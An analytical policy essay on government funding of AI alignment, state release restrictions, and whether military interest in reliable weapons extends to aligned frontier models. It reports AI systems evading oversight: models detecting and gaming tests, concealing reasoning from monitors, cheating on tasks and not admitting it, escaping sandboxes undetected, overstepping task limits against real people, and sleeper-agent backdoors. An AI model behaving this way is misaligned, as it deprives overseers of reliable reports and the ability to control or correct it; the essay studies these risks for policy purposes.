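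Britain can do all this without slowing down its own companies, because few of the leading developers are British. For the same reason, it depends on foreign companies to show it their models, and no British law requires them to. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). American security concerns had interfered with a close ally's safety tests.

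### How the spending compares

The sums below are for different years and purposes, so only very large differences between them mean much.

| Spending | Sum | Period | What to keep in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2024 | Mostly testing for misuse |
| Pentagon agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Up to $800 million | From July 2025 | Four ceilings of $200 million, not payments |
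| Pentagon request for autonomous systems | $13.4 billion | Fiscal year 2026 | Mostly drones and other vehicles |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million | Each year | Covers misuse as well as loss of control |
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million | Total by February 2026 | Includes money from companies and charities |
| British military drones and other autonomous systems | More than £4 billion | The current parliament | Mostly hardware |
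| Chinese military AI equipment | More than $1.6 billion | Each year | CSET's estimate from 2021, before ChatGPT |

The Pentagon's four agreements are the fairest comparison with CAISI, the civilian institute that tests frontier models, because both concern such models. The Pentagon was prepared to spend up to 80 times as much on using frontier models as Congress had allowed CAISI for a year. Military testers have their own budgets, which would narrow the gap, but little of that money is likely to go to checking whether a model shares its overseers' goals.

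Comparing spending on research with spending on drones is less fair. A hundred alignment researchers at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, less than a single F-35 fighter, so a government that took the problem very seriously might still spend far less on it than on aircraft. Computing power could add much more to the cost, since experiments on frontier models need the same expensive chips as the models themselves.

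China has no obvious equivalent to the British figures. Members of its safety association fund their research from their own budgets, which cover work on content and cybersecurity as well as loss of control. American spending will now be similarly hard to isolate, because the June memorandum spreads the research across agencies without specifying an amount for any of them.

### Models that governments have held back

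In June 2026, days after Anthropic unveiled the frontier models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both offline to comply. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that two weeks later officials let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of network defenders, while Fable 5 stayed unavailable for longer. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers.

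The administration delayed the most advanced products of two American companies even though it says the United States is in a race with China. Its stated reason was that hackers might use the models. That is a concern about misuse rather than loss of control, because a model that writes a working attack on request is under its user's control.

Fable 5 may have been slightly different. Anthropic had presented it as a safer version of Mythos and worked with officials to strengthen its security before releasing it again. If officials were worried that users could get around its safeguards, part of the problem was that the model didn't reliably do what Anthropic intended. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found that the model posed no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters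 that almost nobody in his industry thought the action had a factual basis.

Other governments have delayed or blocked models for reasons less related to loss of control. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over its handling of personal data. Chinese regulators kept Baidu's Ernie Bot from the general public for months, mainly to control its content. None of these governments justified its decision by claiming that the developer couldn't control the model.

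The June episode shows that Washington could act on such a finding. The executive order of June 2 created no power to block a release, but within days the Commerce Department used export controls to block one. Export controls would also work on a model that had tried to copy itself out of a laboratory. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that officials were deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." The lack of process also matters for control, because a developer that doesn't know which test results would stop a release has a reason not to look for bad ones.

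### Could governments leave alignment to companies?

A finance ministry might reasonably refuse to fund any of this work, because companies already want their models to do what customers ask, employ many of the best alignment researchers, and have the models and chips. Company leaders also acknowledge the danger. At a UN Security Council meeting on September 23, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic named loss of control as one of two major risks. Nguyen's *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) accepts that self-regulation can be effective, but argues that safety and public trust also require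 working with the government.

Companies fund a good deal of alignment research, including some of Britain's, but how long they will continue is less certain. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Ten months later both of the team's leaders had left and the company had dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the work to other teams and still does alignment research, but nobody outside the company could hold it to the promise.

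Even a company that keeps its promises has a reason to spend too little on safety. Suppose a month's delay would cost a developer $500 million and remove a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident. The accident would cost the company $50 billion and everyone else $1 trillion. On average, waiting saves the company $50 million, a tenth of what it costs, so the company releases the model. But waiting saves everyone else $1 billion, so a government that counted their losses would want the company to wait. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but as long as other people would bear most of the damage, the company has too little reason to prevent it. A government afraid of losing a race may also decide not to wait, so public funding doesn't guarantee a better decision.

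Market pressure works best on faults that customers can see. If a model refuses ordinary requests, customers complain and the company fixes it. Customers won't complain about a model that gives good answers while concealing something from its overseers. Faults are also harder to correct in military use, because a supplier can't see what users ask on classified networks and won't learn about many of the failures there.

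Companies sometimes find and report such problems themselves. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations only after the model had acted, but no law required it to do so, and the suspension must have made some of its research harder.

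The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to rely on faith in institutions to accept AI outputs when they could have verifiable evidence. A government could get that evidence without doing all the research itself. It could pay a few hundred independent testers to repeat the companies' tests, and make access for them a condition of military contracts. The Pentagon has already shown that it will drop a supplier over contract terms.

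## Does wanting controllable weapons lead a state to want aligned frontier AI?

If generals came to see a misaligned model as a defective weapon, alignment research would gain a customer with a large budget. Some specialists in military technology give reasons to expect this. Others think states will settle for models that work fast and follow orders, and will worry about hidden faults only after one has caused serious damage.

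### The argument from self-interest

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office was responsible for the weapons directive, makes the first part of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He writes that "militaries want their systems to work" and that a system with large safety flaws, by definition, doesn't work well. He told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that commanders and operators are "strongly incentivized to get it right" because their lives may depend on the weapon.

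Soldiers can also refuse to use a weapon they don't trust. Paul Scharre's article *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* is introduced with the line "If warfighters don't trust the technology, they won't use it." Scharre, a former Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the Patriot missile system as an example in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). After Patriot shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the US military effectively took it offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq because nobody could rely on it to spare friendly pilots.

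A disobedient model would probably harm its owner first too, because it would be running on its owner's network with the data and passwords its owner gave it. Scharre describes AI "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its users, as a new kind of insider threat. Armed forces have long guarded against human insiders by vetting people, limiting what each person can see, and requiring two people for the most dangerous tasks.

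They also have offices that could add alignment to acceptance tests, so they wouldn't need a new agency. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment and national security, lists a recent law that requires the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for AI before they buy it, including commercial models for classified networks. The Pentagon's AI office defines alignment as a measure of whether models "represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs".

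The same paper makes the most ambitious version of the argument. Until recently, models weren't capable enough for the most valuable military work. As they improve, their use becomes limited by how far anyone can trust them, and the advantage goes to "whoever can deploy systems they can actually rely on". On this view, an army would pay for alignment to gain a military advantage, as it does for better engines.

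Horowitz himself doesn't claim that wanting controllable weapons leads a state to want aligned frontier AI. His article is about algorithms for specific tasks and excludes AI that can take a broad instruction and work out the steps itself. He told Schneider that it is hard to know how to test large language models for safety-critical uses, and that the incentives soldiers in the field face don't necessarily apply to senior leaders who ask an AI system what to do.

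People can also trust a weapon more or less than they should. Horowitz describes how people often trust a new technology too much, then too little, and only later about the right amount. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better repeating ones that they didn't trust. But commanders don't always reject what they distrust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, called it a serious problem that officers can approve such technologies without trusting them, though that evidence is three years old.

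### Testing under realistic conditions

The Pentagon's rules for weapons and AI require realistic testing, human judgment, traceability and the ability to deactivate a system. Officials might extend these requirements to frontier models, but each depends on something that is true of most weapons and may not be true of a model that does research, attacks networks or plans campaigns.

Realistic testing works best on a bounded task, such as shooting down drones with a gun turret. A planning model is harder to test because it might be asked about anything from a blockade to a coup, and wars keep producing situations that nobody trained it for. Some research tasks are narrow enough to test. If a model proposes a new alloy, a laboratory can make the alloy and see whether it cracks. But the same model might also write training data for its successor, and CNAS warns that a misaligned model in that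 role could pass its faults on to every later model.

Tests are also less useful when the system can detect them, as frontier models often can. According to *Off Target*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, indicated that it might be in a test in over 80 percent of some alignment tests, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with this awareness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in December 2026 that newer models also sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

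Realistic testing of AI agents for cyber operations is itself dangerous. AISI gave its test agents internet access to find out what they could do with the tools a real attacker would have. A small number of them used that access to act against real people, going well beyond their task. Artillery can be tested on a fenced range with a safety officer, but a realistic test of a hacking agent may need a connection to everyone else's computers. Testers can build a copy of the internet instead, but this gives the model another clue that it is being tested.

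Testing offices also need early access to models. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge during development, before any acceptance test. In September, after the White House had asked companies to withhold models from the British, Ross Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

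### Human judgment

A person can exercise judgment over a weapon only if they can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. *Off Target* describes an early experiment in which the people overseeing a system could not tell success from failure. Researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects by having people watch it through a camera and reward success. The arm instead learned to put itself between the camera and the object, because this looked like a grasp to the people in the loop and they rewarded it.

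Suppose a planning model reads 5,000 intelligence reports and recommends bombing a bridge. An officer can judge whether the bridge is a lawful target and whether the aircraft can reach it. But to check whether the model left out the one report saying that refugees cross the bridge every morning, the officer would have to read the reports, which is the work the model was supposed to do. Scharre expects that as AI takes over more of this work, people won't be able to supervise all of it effectively and will have to trust the system.

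People may trust an automated system too easily. Horowitz cites an experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system, some with the help of a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse than those without it, because they missed events it failed to point out and sometimes followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other evidence they knew to be correct. In CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), Emelia Probasco raises a related problem, which is how growing reliance on AI might affect officers' judgment.

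Research can be an exception. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Cyber operations are a mixed case, because an operator can see that an attack shut down the right server but may not know what else the agent did or whether it kept a password.

### Traceability

After a turret fires at the wrong aircraft, investigators can usually work out from its logs which track it followed and which rule applied. The nearest equivalent for a frontier model is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. A second model often reads this reasoning and the first model's actions, and flags anything that looks wrong. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing a model before use, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterward. The written reasoning helps with all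 three.

Monitoring is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., AISI, December 2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without showing its work, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could plan quite a lot that its overseers never read.

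Newer models were also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when testers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use, so the result shows only that they can do it. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied the same two abilities at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They regard both as imperfect measures, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

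Asking the model what it did is a poor substitute. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested on hacking tasks cheated, and that most didn't admit it when asked. A military buyer could make matters worse by rejecting any model whose reasoning contains a suspicious sentence. Developers would then have a reason to train models not to write such sentences, and *Off Target* warns that this training may hide the problem without removing it.

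### The ability to deactivate

Even if somebody notices a fault in time, an off switch works only if it can still reach the system. A turret stays where the Army put it, but a cyber agent's job is to get into other computers, which takes the same skills it would need to copy itself elsewhere. CNAS points out that once an agent had copied itself, its operators would lose most of their power to change it or shut it down.

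AISI's December report describes a test of something close to this. Models tried to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The result is less alarming because this was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, it refused to try in 64 percent of its runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. But the success rate more than tripled, and an army that wants an agent for offensive hacking might well turn some safeguards off.

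In research, deactivation may come too late. If a model has spent three months writing training data for its successor, switching it off doesn't remove whatever it put in that data. In planning, a headquarters that has prepared a whole campaign with one model may depend on it too much to switch it off partway through, even if the rules allow it. *Off Target* recommends buying from at least two independent developers, partly so that one model can check another. Having a second supplier would also make it easier to switch off the first supplier's model.

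### When testing pays and when it doesn't

Even if better tests existed, a state would have to want them enough to wait for the results. Suppose a state values the harm from a failure, including money, lives and lost wars, at 100 units, and extra testing would cut the chance of that failure from 4 percent to 1 percent. The testing would prevent 3 units of harm on average, so it would be worthwhile if it set the state back by 2 units.

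Now suppose testing also causes a delay, which adds 5 percentage points to the chance of losing a race that the state values at 60. The delay raises the expected loss from testing by 3, to a total of 5. Testing would then be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of failure by more than 5 percentage points, which is impossible because the risk was only 4 percent to begin with. A perfectly rational government that cares about failure would therefore skip the test.

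The result depends heavily on how much the delay raises the chance of losing. If it added only 1 percentage point, the total loss from testing would be 2.6, and testing would again be worthwhile. The result also depends on how frightened the state is. Horowitz argues that nuclear powers are more likely to take risks with AI if they doubt that their forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. In the example, such a state might value the race at 120 instead of 60, which would raise the total loss from testing to 8.

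The example leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **The rival's choices.** If both sides test for equally long, neither falls behind and the cost returns to 2. Each would need some way to know that the other was really testing.
- **Harm to other people.** If a failure also cost other countries 100, the testing would be worth 6 to the world and still only 3 to the state.
- **Failures that lose the race.** A model that wrecks its owner's networks could hand victory to the rival. Counting that loss too makes a failure cost 160 and the testing worth 4.8, which is just short of the cost.
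- **Tests that the model recognizes.** The true risk might fall only from 4 percent to 3 percent, even if the results seem to show 1 percent. The testing would then be worth 1 and wouldn't pay even without a race.
- **Disasters that nobody can reverse.** If a failure cost 1,000, the testing would be worth 30 and the race would hardly matter. Officials have to believe in such a disaster before they will count it.

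Trust can also speed up adoption. If commanders refuse to use a model until someone has tested it, skipping the test saves no time. This is the argument from self-interest, and it holds only where commanders do refuse.

### The case that states want something else

Skeptics think states want obedience and speed from AI. The most obvious evidence is the Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum, which ranks delay as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* also describes developers adding features, including automated target recognition, to a system that units were using in combat. Updates arrived in days, and adoption "races ahead of doctrine, training, and oversight". Scharre told 80,000 Hours that war could come to resemble stock trading, where programs act in milliseconds and people can't step in, and raised the possibility of a "flash war".

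*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that military use of these models is heading for a race to the bottom on safety standards, which would harm American security itself. A state can have an interest in alignment and still fail to act on it.

An obedient model can also satisfy its owner without being aligned. Suppose a general orders a model to clear a backlog of 2,000 security alerts by Friday, and the model simply marks them all as resolved. The general is pleased, and nobody learns for months that a real intruder set off one of the alerts. The model did what the order literally asked for, and the general's staff would probably rate it highly.

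The owner of a weapon that gets out of control doesn't always suffer first, either. States have also differed in how carefully they design software they can't recall. Scharre contrasts two cyberweapons that spread much further than their makers intended. Stuxnet, built to damage Iranian centrifuges, reached computers in 150 countries, but its designers had included safeguards that prevented collateral damage. Russia's NotPetya had no such safeguards, and in 2017 it spread beyond Ukraine and did $10 billion in damage worldwide.

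The skeptics also argue that states respond to failures they have seen. The Patriot went offline after it had killed people twice. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after its agents had acted against real people. The institute then tightened the agents' internet access, added real-time monitoring and resumed most testing by October. This is a rare case of a government body accepting delay to control frontier models, and it deserves some credit, although the delay was short and came after the harm.

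### An interest in the faults that show

A position between these two is that military self-interest motivates states to fix unreliability they can see, but mostly not misalignment that is hidden or slow. *Off Target* distinguishes the two problems in ways that support this view. Greater capability makes an unreliable targeting program more accurate, but it makes a program that has learned the wrong goal better at hitting the wrong targets. A misaligned program may also look fine in every test, as the video-game agent did until researchers moved the coin, whereas users notice the scattered mistakes of an unreliable one.

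This seems to fit the evidence best. It explains why the Pentagon has detailed rules for weapons that hit the wrong thing, and why hijacked agents and hacking get more official attention than a model's own goals. It also explains why Horowitz's argument is convincing for a missile but much less so for a model that helps design its successor.

But armed forces do sometimes spend money to prevent harm they can't see. They look for spies among people with spotless records, because earlier spies had them too. *Off Target* proposes a similar precaution for AI, in which a team of testers would play the part of a disloyal model. With the same email accounts and access to code as the real model, they would try to do damage without setting off any alarms. This tests the safeguards around the model, so it doesn't matter whether the model can recognize a test. Officers who are used to exercises against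 a pretend enemy would find the idea familiar. Such tests wouldn't make the model aligned, but they would extend the military interest in control further than the middle view suggests.

Armies may also find alignment harder to define than companies do. A developer can train a model to be honest and harmless in nearly every context, but a military model has to deceive the enemy, keep secrets from people without clearance and help to use force, while doing none of this to its own side. A state that strongly wants an aligned model might still be unable to specify how it should behave.

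### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to a few questions of fact.

| Question | Self-interest is enough | States want speed and obedience | Only visible faults count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do serious hidden faults show up early as small failures? | Usually | Sometimes, but states wait for a large one | Often not |
| Do methods that make weapons reliable also catch misalignment? | Mostly, with more staff and money | Perhaps, but officials will cut them short | Only in part |
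| How much ground does a state lose by testing? | Little, because trusted systems spread faster | Enough to make it skip the tests | Little for short tests, more for open-ended research |
| Who pays when a model fails? | Mainly its owner | Often somebody else | The owner, perhaps years later |

The most important question is probably whether hidden faults give small early warnings. If they do, ordinary military caution may be enough. According to a CNAS summary of Ben Hayum's *Sovereign Agents*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in summer 2026 that AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. These escapes were useful warnings because people noticed them.

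Other faults may give no warning. Anthropic's researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears. The models passed standard safety tests, and the bad behavior survived further training meant to remove it. The experiment shows that tests can miss such a fault, but not how often ordinary training produces one, because the researchers planted it deliberately.

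Many of the tools that could reveal misalignment would also reveal tampering by an enemy, which armed forces already want to guard against. The money they spend looking for Chinese or Russian back doors may therefore also fund some alignment research, even if they don't call it that.
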